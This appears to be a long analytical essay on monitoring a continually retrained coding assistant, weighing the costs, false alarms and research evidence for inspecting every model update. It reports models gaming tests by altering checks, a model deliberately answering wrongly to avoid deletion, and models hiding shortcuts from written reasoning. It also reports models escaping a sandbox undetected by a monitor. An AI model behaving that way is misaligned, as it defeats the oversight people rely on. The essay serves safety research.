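(The exact multiple of *d* is (*k* − 1)/2 if the test starts right after the last update in the cycle. The difference matters only when *k* is small.)

With an update every 4.8 hours and a test after every tenth, a bad version stays in use for about 25 hours on average, including an hour of testing and half an hour to roll back. If CodeBot gets a million requests a day and the bad version mishandles one in a thousand, it gives over a thousand harmful answers in that time. Testing after every update reduces the time to an hour and a half, and the harmful answers to about 60.

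The formula assumes that the first test catches the problem. If each test had an independent 50% chance of catching it, the harmful version would stay up for another two days on average. But the chances aren't independent, because a test suite that lacks the right prompt will lack it next time too. The harmful version could then stay up until a user complains.

If the developer holds every candidate until it passes, users are exposed only to harm that the tests can't detect, but every improvement arrives later by the length of the test. An extra hour hardly matters for a product retrained every few weeks. Cursor's training depends on frequent releases, though, and if an extra hour of checking lengthened a five-hour cycle to six, the number of updates would fall from 4.8 a day to 4.

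Much of this waiting is avoidable. A developer can run internal checks and behavioural tests at the same time on different machines, so the delay is only as long as the slower of the two. Sixteen GPUs could process the text for a crosscoder in under an hour. Extra machines also prevent a queue when updates arrive faster than one set of machines can test them. If a candidate arrives every ten minutes and testing takes an hour, six sets of machines will keep up, although each candidate is still delayed by an hour.

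A canary release falls between the two kinds of check. Giving a candidate to 1% of users for a day creates about as much total exposure as giving it to everyone for 14 minutes, but the other 99% wait a day longer for it.

False alarms add further delay when each update builds on the one before. Suppose CodeBot gets 1,000 updates a day, a check wrongly stops 1% of them, and training halts for two hours while someone investigates each one. Every 1,000 updates then include ten halts totalling 20 hours, so they take 44 hours instead of 24, and CodeBot gets only about 545 updates a day. The developer could avoid most of this delay by continuing to train a copy during the review and discarding the copy if the alarm was real. With personal adapters, a false alarm delays only that user's updates.

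### People to answer the alarms

At a false alarm rate of 1% and two hours per review, both assumed, the work grows in proportion to the number of updates:

| Updates a day | False alarms a day | Staff hours a day | Reviewers working eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Part of one person's job |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |

A 1% false alarm rate is a reasonable target for a working detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after answering. At that rate, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

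The false-alarm rate can be much higher on harmless cases that look harmful. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless conversations that resembled a gradual attack. If CodeBot spends a week learning mainly from security testers, its updates may set off far more alarms than usual. If 7% of a thousand daily updates set off false alarms, staff would need 140 hours a day to review them.

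Developers can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the alarm threshold, but they will then miss more real problems. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is harmful. Alfano and colleagues let up to 5% of a difficult set of harmless transcripts trigger an alarm, and caught 93% of harmful passages. At a 5% false-alarm rate, checking a thousand updates a day would take 100 staff hours a day.

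These rates are per prompt or per conversation, so a developer can't apply them directly to updates. Suppose a check runs 300 prompts through a new version and raises an alarm if any prompt exceeds a threshold that harmless updates exceed on 1% of prompts. The check would flag 95% of harmless updates, because the chance of all 300 prompts staying under the threshold is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The developer has to base the alarm on the average across prompts, or on the number of prompts over the threshold, and measure its false alarm rate on updates known to be harmless.

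If harmful updates are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good check. Suppose one update in 10,000 is harmful, and the check catches 90% of harmful updates but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Every 10,000 updates would then produce an average of 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 would be real. With 1,000 updates a day, reviewers would see a real alarm about every 11 days, and might well have become careless by then. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

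A second check on the flagged updates greatly reduces the reviewers' work. Suppose it clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. Then one in seven of the remaining alarms is real, and review time for a thousand updates falls from 20 hours a day to one. However, the two checks together catch only 81% of harmful updates, down from 90% with the first check alone. The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. Another probe trained on the same examples would probably clear fewer of the false alarms.

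Anthropic already uses software to reduce its reviewers' work in this way. IT之家 reports that its monitoring of AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the highest priority go to people. At the assumed two hours each, 50 reviews take 100 hours a week. Reading all 100,000 would take 200,000 hours, the full-time work of 5,000 people. The saving depends on the software ranking the transcripts correctly, and we can't tell from these totals how many real problems were among the 99,950 that people didn't see.

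For personal adapters, the developer may not need a person to review each alarm. If a check flags one user's adapter, software can restore the previous night's copy. If the alarm was false, the user loses one night of learning. Staff could then examine only groups of similar alarms, which may have a single cause, such as a mistake in the reward.

Real alarms take longer than false ones because someone has to find the cause. If each investigation takes 40 hours, one real alarm every 11 days adds about 3.6 hours of work a day to the 20 that false alarms take. At this scale, reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms.

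### When inspecting every update pays for itself

Inspecting every update is worth the money when

*N*(*c* + *f* · *r*) < *q* · *g* · *L*

The left side is the daily cost, where *N* is the number of updates a day, *c* is the machine cost of one check, *f* is the false alarm rate and *r* is the cost of a review. The right side is the daily benefit, where *q* is the number of harmful updates a day, *g* is the share of them that inspection catches in time, excluding any the existing behavioural tests would have caught anyway, and *L* is the loss avoided per catch. A tool that finds 90% of harmful updates has a *g* of zero if the tests find the same ones just as early.

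*L* is the hardest to estimate, so it makes sense to solve for it:

break-even *L* = *N*(*c* + *f* · *r*) / (*q* · *g*)

Every input in the next table is an assumption. In the column for five batches a day, the check uses a crosscoder and some follow-up experiments. The checks in the other columns use fewer resources and compare activations on a fixed set of prompts.

| | Five batches a day | 1,000 batches a day | A million adapters a day |
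|---|---|---|---|
| Machine cost per check, *c* | $100 | $1 | $0.05 |
| False alarm rate, *f* | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of a review, *r* | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Cost per day | $510 | $3,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Harmful updates a day, *q* | 0.005 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Added share caught in time, *g* | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Break-even loss, *L* | $340,000 | $100,000 | $68,000 |

At five batches a day, inspection would catch one extra harmful update about every 22 months, and would pay for itself if that catch avoided a loss of $340,000. This seems a low bar for an assistant that writes code for many companies, since one version that inserts insecure code could cost its users far more. But the figure leaves out the people who build and maintain the tool, who are the main expense at five batches a day. One engineer at $1,000 a day raises the break-even loss to about a million dollars. At a thousand batches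 a day, the same engineer raises the break-even loss only from $100,000 to $133,000.

The million adapters have the lowest break-even loss, $68,000, but inspecting them is the hardest to justify. A bad adapter usually affects one person's assistant, whereas a bad shared update reaches every user, and few adapter failures would cost that much. Human review accounts for almost all of the expense. If software restores flagged adapters automatically and each false alarm costs the user an assumed 10 cents' worth of lost learning, the daily cost falls to $51,000 and the break-even loss to $1,700. Inspecting every adapter could then make sense, if the check is as good as the table assumes.

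The inputs that affect cost most also differ between developers. Halving the false alarm rate saves 1% of the cost for a developer with five batches a day, a third for one with a thousand, and nearly half for one with a million adapters. A cheaper crosscoder would lower costs for the first developer but not the third.

The developer and its users may also disagree about *L*. Users bear much of the damage from insecure code, so a developer that counts only its own lost revenue will inspect less than its users would want. Irreversible losses make *L* even larger.

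A developer can inspect only some updates, so comparing inspection of every update with no inspection overstates its value. In the earlier example of a thousand batches a day, inspecting every twentieth batch against a fixed baseline would cut the cost from $3,000 a day to $150. Lasting damage would still be present at the next inspection, at most about half an hour later. If the added share caught in time therefore falls only from 30% to 25%, the break-even loss is $6,000, which makes inspection easy to justify.

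Inspecting every batch instead of every twentieth costs another $2,850 a day and catches one more harmful update every 200 days, so each extra catch costs $570,000. A developer should pay that if a single bad batch can do serious damage within half an hour, or if damage often disappears from the weights before the next inspection. Otherwise the money would probably do more good spent on a better check at every twentieth batch, or on more behavioural tests.

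## Whether internal inspection finds harm that tests miss

The break-even figures assumed that inspection catches 30% of the harmful updates that behavioural tests miss. That number was a guess, and experiments so far haven't produced a better estimate. In most of them, researchers deliberately trained a fault into a model and checked whether its activations revealed the fault sooner or more clearly than its answers did. An experiment is more relevant to CodeBot if the fault arose by itself, if the researchers also looked hard for it with ordinary tests, and if they examined individual updates, not just a finished model.

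### Early warning of emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then talked about harming people and taking over the world in answer to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

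At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations, as follows:

1. Run 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
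2. Take the top 1,000 features and add each one to the original model's activations while it answers. Keep those that make it misbehave.
3. Subtract the same features from the fine-tuned models' activations, to check that this makes them behave better.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers think a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their view, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, and these characters also behave badly in other ways.

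The early warning came from another experiment, in which Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

So the internal feature moved at a lower proportion of bad data than the test score did. This doesn't show that it moved earlier in training, because each proportion was a separate, fully trained model, and Wang and colleagues didn't follow one model from update to update to see which signal changed first. The test also had only 44 prompts. Even if they were independent, a clean score would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 7%. It is therefore unclear whether the models trained on 5% bad data were misbehaving in ways the prompts didn't reveal, or had only moved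 in that direction. If they had only moved in that direction, the alarm would be false, strictly speaking, though a developer would probably still want to know that something was wrong with the data.

A more detailed behavioural test might have narrowed the gap. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures different kinds of misbehaviour separately, and finds that a low overall rate can hide large shifts in individual behaviours. A single rate also depends on the choice of prompts, the grading model and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned.

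Wang and colleagues' work on cheating shows how much the choice of test matters. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheats, for instance by skipping the checks it is supposed to pass. A second model, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat by itself during reinforcement learning because its grader didn't detect when it altered those checks, and by the end it cheated about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the 44 prompts, yet the toxic persona was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a copy trained on honest solutions. Wang and colleagues then wrote tests for subtler faults and found that both models had become more likely to give confident answers that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal.

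In this case the feature gave a useful hint, and ordinary tests found the problem. A developer with only the 44 prompts would have approved both models. A developer with the better tests wouldn't have needed the feature, but might not have thought to write those tests without it. o3-mini is the most realistic example in the paper because nobody gave it examples of cheating, but Wang and colleagues report the internal warning for GPT-4o, where they had deliberately introduced the fault.

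They acknowledge that their task was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked features using only text from the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading through those 100 features might have become suspicious, but it is an open question whether that person could have worked out which ones caused harm without a test that showed the harm.

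*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) has since found similar features in four open-weight models, which supports the causal part of OpenAI's account. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and personas that people use to get around safety training, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

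*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with a different internal signal. Earlier work had reported that the weights of a small LoRA adapter change direction abruptly as a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The weights turned abruptly in the first phase but not in the later ones, and across all of training such signals didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. The study used one model and mainly one dataset, and it didn't test persona features. Still, the result means that a developer shouldn't treat a sudden turn in the weights as a sign of misalignment, or its absence as a sign of safety.

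### Which signal changes first during training

To find out whether internal signals give a warning in time, researchers have to track both those signals and test results through the same training run. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They found directions in the original model's activations for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten optimizer steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

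They then trained a small statistical model to predict, from those seven numbers, the share of answers a behavioural test would grade as misaligned. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if the real share was above 6%. On three datasets it hadn't been trained on, the monitor missed 1.8% of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of 251 safe ones. At that false alarm rate, a product with five harmless updates a day would get a false alarm every ten days on average.

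A further experiment makes it unlikely that the monitor was only detecting that training had happened. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in one set of runs and sensible answers in the other. Training on the sensible answers also moved the activations a long way, 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones in the Llama model. Even so, the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

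The monitor did not dependably give earlier warning than the behavioural test. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The median lead was zero. All five of the monitor's false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so it sometimes detected a change early. Since the checkpoints were ten steps apart, a lead of a few steps would not have been visible.

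Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly a low-compute way to decide when to run the full behavioural test. That seems right, partly because the monitor learned from the behavioural test's scores, so it is best at finding what that test would have found. It also needs suitable examples of harm to learn from. In a later test with a larger training set, they withheld the three datasets of harmful advice, and the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, the only remaining dataset that had made all the models dangerous, it missed 68%.

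Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that frequent behavioural tests may be enough for this harm. They trained 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They measured misalignment by having each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds.

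They also tested checkpoints every few steps during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task. One DeepSeek model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and showed no significant misalignment, then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping at the last good checkpoint kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%.

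This required no access to the activations. A deployment gate would have stopped the finished models anyway, since their misbehaviour was plain by then. The frequent tests only made it possible to keep most of the training. The comparison favours behavioural tests more than real use would, though, because Schreiber and Goldstein knew what they were looking for. Finding "no significant misalignment" in 720 answers also doesn't exclude a small amount. When they used medical data instead of code, stopping early avoided the untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

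### Predicting the change from the training data

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the search for early warning to the data, before training starts. A persona vector is the direction for a trait such as malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can find one from only a written description of the trait. The software gets the model to answer questions with and without the trait, then subtracts one set's average activations from the other's, as for a refusal direction.

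To predict what a dataset will do, the developer lets the current model write its own answer *ŷ* to every training prompt *x*, and compares it with the answer *y* in the dataset:

predicted shift = (1/*n*) × Σ *v* · (*h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ))

*v* is the persona vector and *h* is the model's average activation over an answer. If the answers in the dataset average 5 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 3, the predicted shift is +2, so training on this data should make the model more flattering. If the model's own answers also averaged 5, the predicted shift would be zero, because the data would be no more flattering than the model already is. Chen and colleagues found that such predictions could flag whole datasets and individual examples that would change a model's character for the worse.

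This would be valuable for a developer who retrains every few hours, because the check can run before any weights change. At the prices assumed for CodeBot, reading a billion tokens of answers would cost about $100, and generating the model's own answers for comparison would cost about $830. But the formula doesn't suit reinforcement learning as it stands, because the training answers are the model's own. Since *y* and *ŷ* then come from the same source, the predicted shift is close to zero whatever the reward encourages. The developer would have to compare highly rewarded answers with poorly rewarded ones instead, and would need evidence that this works.

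Persona vectors also detect only the traits that someone has chosen, and they may be too sensitive for routine use. Nghiem and colleagues tried a vector for "evil" as an alternative to their seven directions. It missed only 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of safe ones, which would mean more than one false alarm a day for a product updated five times a day. They adapted the method themselves and applied it to checkpoints rather than training data, so their result doesn't establish how accurate the original predictions are.

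### Faults that the auditors were not told about

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what harm they were looking for. In two other studies, investigators had to find what was unusual about a model without being told what it was, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know what the latest training changed.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the better-known of them, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the reward models used in training, including things no user would want, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not discover it.

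The successful teams used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that some of these teams used autoencoder features to identify a problem they hadn't known about and trace it to the data. This is good evidence that interpretability can contribute to a real investigation, but weaker evidence that tests alone would have failed, because only one team lost and it had neither the weights nor the data. A team with the training data but no weights would have been a more informative comparison. A developer like CodeBot's always has both the weights and the data, and may find it easier to search the log of user reactions for something strange than to search the activations.

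*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested many more models and used an AI agent as the investigator. The 33 fine-tuned models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice and showed emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Minder and colleagues or other researchers had planted all of these faults.

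Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, was to run 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after fine-tuning, and average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then listed the tokens that this average difference most resembles. They also added the difference to the model's activations while it answered everyday questions, which made its answers drift towards the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list contained words like "culinary", and with the difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke with something like a cookery manual.

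The agent, based on GPT-5, received these results and could ask each model five questions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models and most of the details for 30%. A second agent, which could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations, identified the subject for 39% and most of the details for 1%. Without asking any questions, the first agent still identified the subject for 82%.

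This is a large advantage, and the baseline was reasonably fair. The second agent could ask ten times as many questions and also received the model's ordinary answers to the 20 questions used for the lens. But the agents' task was to discover what the training had been about, not whether it had caused harm. From the lens results alone, the agent noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. A behavioural suite that asked for medical or financial advice might well have caught those three too. The second agent also did very well on the secret-word models, which talked openly about the game they had learned.

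The traces also fade when training is less narrow. When Minder and colleagues added just 4,000 ordinary web texts to the 40,000 examples of false facts, the traces shrank substantially, and in a small Llama model they almost disappeared. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average score was above 2 out of 5. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in the Llama model, so the traces faded partly because the fault was smaller. In the other models, the beliefs survived much better than the traces did. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

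A night's training data for CodeBot would resemble the mixed data much more than the narrow data. If mixing in other data as half of the total is enough to hide the subject from the agent, this method would probably miss a few hundred requests for exploits among a night's ordinary programming. TRACE detected harmful shares as low as 5%, but it used reference runs for that kind of harm. Detecting harm without specifying its kind in advance seems to require a much stronger signal.

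### When the tests themselves mislead

A behavioural test can contain the right prompt and still give the wrong answer if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and changes its behaviour. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, and unrealistic data or tool responses can give the test away. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a November 2026 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in earlier models. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

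Recognising a test matters only if the model acts on it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy research institute, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and deliberately submitted wrong ones. It would have passed a safety check for dangerous chemistry knowledge.

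Developers have partly made up for this by reading what models write while they reason, but that is also getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

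凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping a subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

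In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

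These results weaken the case for relying on behaviour alone, but they don't show that inspecting activations would do better. In the sandbox experiment, for example, the monitor saw only actions, so it is unknown whether one that also read activations would have caught more. The models had also been instructed to hide things, and according to 凤凰网科技, AISI gives no figures for how often they do so without being told to.

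An accident at Google shows more clearly how a developer could itself cause the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have overestimated how well it had gone.

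This fault arose from the training process and was not planted, which makes it one of the most relevant cases for a system like CodeBot. A continually learning product adjusts its rewards often, and any adjustment could penalise the model for being open. The case therefore supports having evidence besides the model's written reasoning, either from internal measurements or from checking what the model did. Google could count the shortcuts the model didn't mention, so those shortcuts presumably left signs in its work. A review of the training code might have caught the mistake before it had any effect.

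The best example of internal measurement correcting a misleading test is still Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment score rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness by subtracting one direction from its activations. The fault arose in ordinary training, and the standard behavioural tests had missed it. More realistic tests might also have found some of it, but building them takes longer than subtracting a direction, and the next model may recognise them too.

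### Inspecting checkpoints or inspecting every update

A supporter of checkpoints can accept nearly all of this evidence and still see no reason to inspect every update. The studies mostly examined finished models:

| Study | Origin of the fault | What the researchers examined | Behavioural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Planted, except in one model that learned to cheat | Models before and after whole training runs | 44 prompts, then better tests for the cheating models |
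| Nghiem and colleagues | Planted | Checkpoints ten optimizer steps apart | The test whose scores the monitor learned to predict |
| Marks and colleagues | Planted | One finished model | One team, which also lacked the training data |
| Minder and colleagues | Planted | Models before and after whole training runs | An agent with up to 50 questions |
| Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Arose in ordinary training | One version before release | Standard tests, which the model recognised |

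A developer who looked inside the model once, just before release, could have made every internal finding in the table. Nghiem and colleagues came closest to continuous inspection, and their monitor usually gave no advance warning. An experiment by Minder and colleagues also suggests that a developer may lose little by waiting. They compared some of their fine-tuned models with a much earlier version that had not yet been trained to chat, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. However, the training that planted them came last in these models, and later training might have hidden its effects.

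The case for inspecting every update depends on there being changes that can do harm and are visible after one update but no longer detectable at the next checkpoint. Such a change could disappear before the checkpoint, or it could remain while the signs of it fade.

Later training could plausibly undo a harmful change before a test catches it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 optimizer steps, using about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers on the main test were misaligned. If CodeBot had one bad hour of training during the night followed by several good ones, a check in the morning might find nothing. But recovery may not always be that fast. Rao and colleagues also saw a misaligned model recover after about 40 examples, but the safe answers in their data were much longer than the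 risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

A change that vanishes during training would often be harmless, because with a deployment gate users never get the intermediate weights. A brief change can hurt someone if the weights are deployed as they change, or if the model takes real actions during training, for instance as an agent with internet access. It can also matter if it has lasting effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps, but a thorough test of the final checkpoint detected this.

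Fading signs are more worrying, because the harm is still there when the model reaches users. Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment shows that a false belief can survive in a model while its traces become unreadable. They didn't test what happens when ordinary training comes after the harmful data instead of being mixed in with it. If the traces became unreadable then too, an inspection right after the harmful batch would find something that an inspection the next day would miss. In the Argon run, written signs of shortcuts became scarcer as training continued, but the shortcuts remained and could still be counted.

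None of these studies demonstrates a harmful change that arose by itself, was visible inside the model after a single update, and then escaped both the tests and the internal checks at the next checkpoint. A fairly small experiment could look for one. A researcher would train a model on a day's worth of ordinary data with a short harmful stretch in the middle, saving the weights after every optimizer step. One group of auditors would get every saved version, and another would get only the first and last. Both groups would also have the same behavioural tests. If the first group regularly found lasting harm that the second missed, a developer would have a reason to inspect the updates between checkpoints.

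## Whether internal measurements stay reliable as the model changes

Auditors who compare every saved version of CodeBot need tools that work on every version, but researchers fit a probe to the activations of one set of weights. Suppose the developer trains a probe to detect malware requests on Monday's CodeBot. Nightly training then changes how the network represents malware, and by Friday the probe may be wrong. It will still produce a number for every prompt, so its output won't reveal the problem. A low reading could mean that CodeBot no longer recognises malware, or only that it now represents malware in a slightly different direction.

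### Probes on later versions

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether probes stay reliable after model updates, using a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Duan trained probes to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private personal data and requests that a model should refuse, then changed the models in twelve ways and applied the same probes without retraining. This gave 2,520 cases, each a combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

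Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, had little effect on the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of them. After training with LoRA adapters, 43% lost that much, and 14% fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. A small drop in AUROC can also come with a larger drop in detection. For harmful requests, the median AUROC loss over all updates was only 0.024, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the median probe caught 10 percentage points fewer harmful ones.

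The results depended heavily on what the probe was for. Fifty-seven percent of the probes for private data lost 0.05 or more, compared with 8% of the refusal probes, even though some of the updates had retrained the models' refusals. That is encouraging for CodeBot, where refusals are the main thing to check.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss in probe performance after much heavier training. The study trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models had been trained on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In a simple model where the two kinds of prompt form equal round clouds,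 a turn of θ leaves the probe with cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, probably because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect their output.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both used XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, and the probes Duan trained on it were the stable ones.

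The false alarm rate can change even when AUROC stays steady. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% at the same threshold.

Reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses, may disturb probes less. Tsatsos excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely moved from those of the base models. A probe's reliability also depends on the position where it is applied. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes applied to the activations on the words of a text transferred well between base and later versions. But in four of six model families, probes at the last position, where the model forms its answer, recovered less information after further training, even when new probes were trained for each version.

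Stale probes are often easy to repair. When Duan retrained probes on the new activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the updates had mostly moved the information without erasing it. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions and finds a matrix *A* that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible:

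*A* *h*_new(*x*) ≈ *h*_old(*x*)

The old probe then takes *A* *h*_new(*x*) as input. In a separate set of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70.

This works for a probe that screens users' prompts, but it could hide the changes that a probe for checking updates is meant to detect. Suppose Tuesday's CodeBot has a weaker refusal signal on every malware request. If the developer fits *A* on malware requests, the matrix will turn the weak signal back into the old strong one, and the check will show no change. The developer would have to fit *A* on unrelated prompts.

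### Dictionaries on later versions

A dictionary can be more sensitive than a probe because many dictionary designs count a feature as active only above a threshold, so a small change in activations can switch it on or off. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model and compared activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. After 2,000 examples of a logic task, the raw activations in a late layer still had a similarity of 0.96. For readings from a dictionary fitted to the original model, similarity had fallen to 0.74 after 400 examples and 0.56 after 2,000.

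These figures may reflect changes in the model rather than errors in the dictionary. Chopra interprets them that way, and such changes are what an auditor wants to know about. Old dictionaries have also been useful in practice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a dictionary fitted to the base model to find the toxic persona in later versions of GPT-4o. Tsatsos describes earlier tests by other researchers in which a base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of a Mistral chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary fitted to the chat model. However, the base model's dictionary reproduced a small Gemma chat model's activations poorly.

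Refitting the dictionary doesn't always help. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries fitted to fine-tuned models reproduced activations more accurately than dictionaries fitted to base models, but were far worse at detecting machine-generated text.

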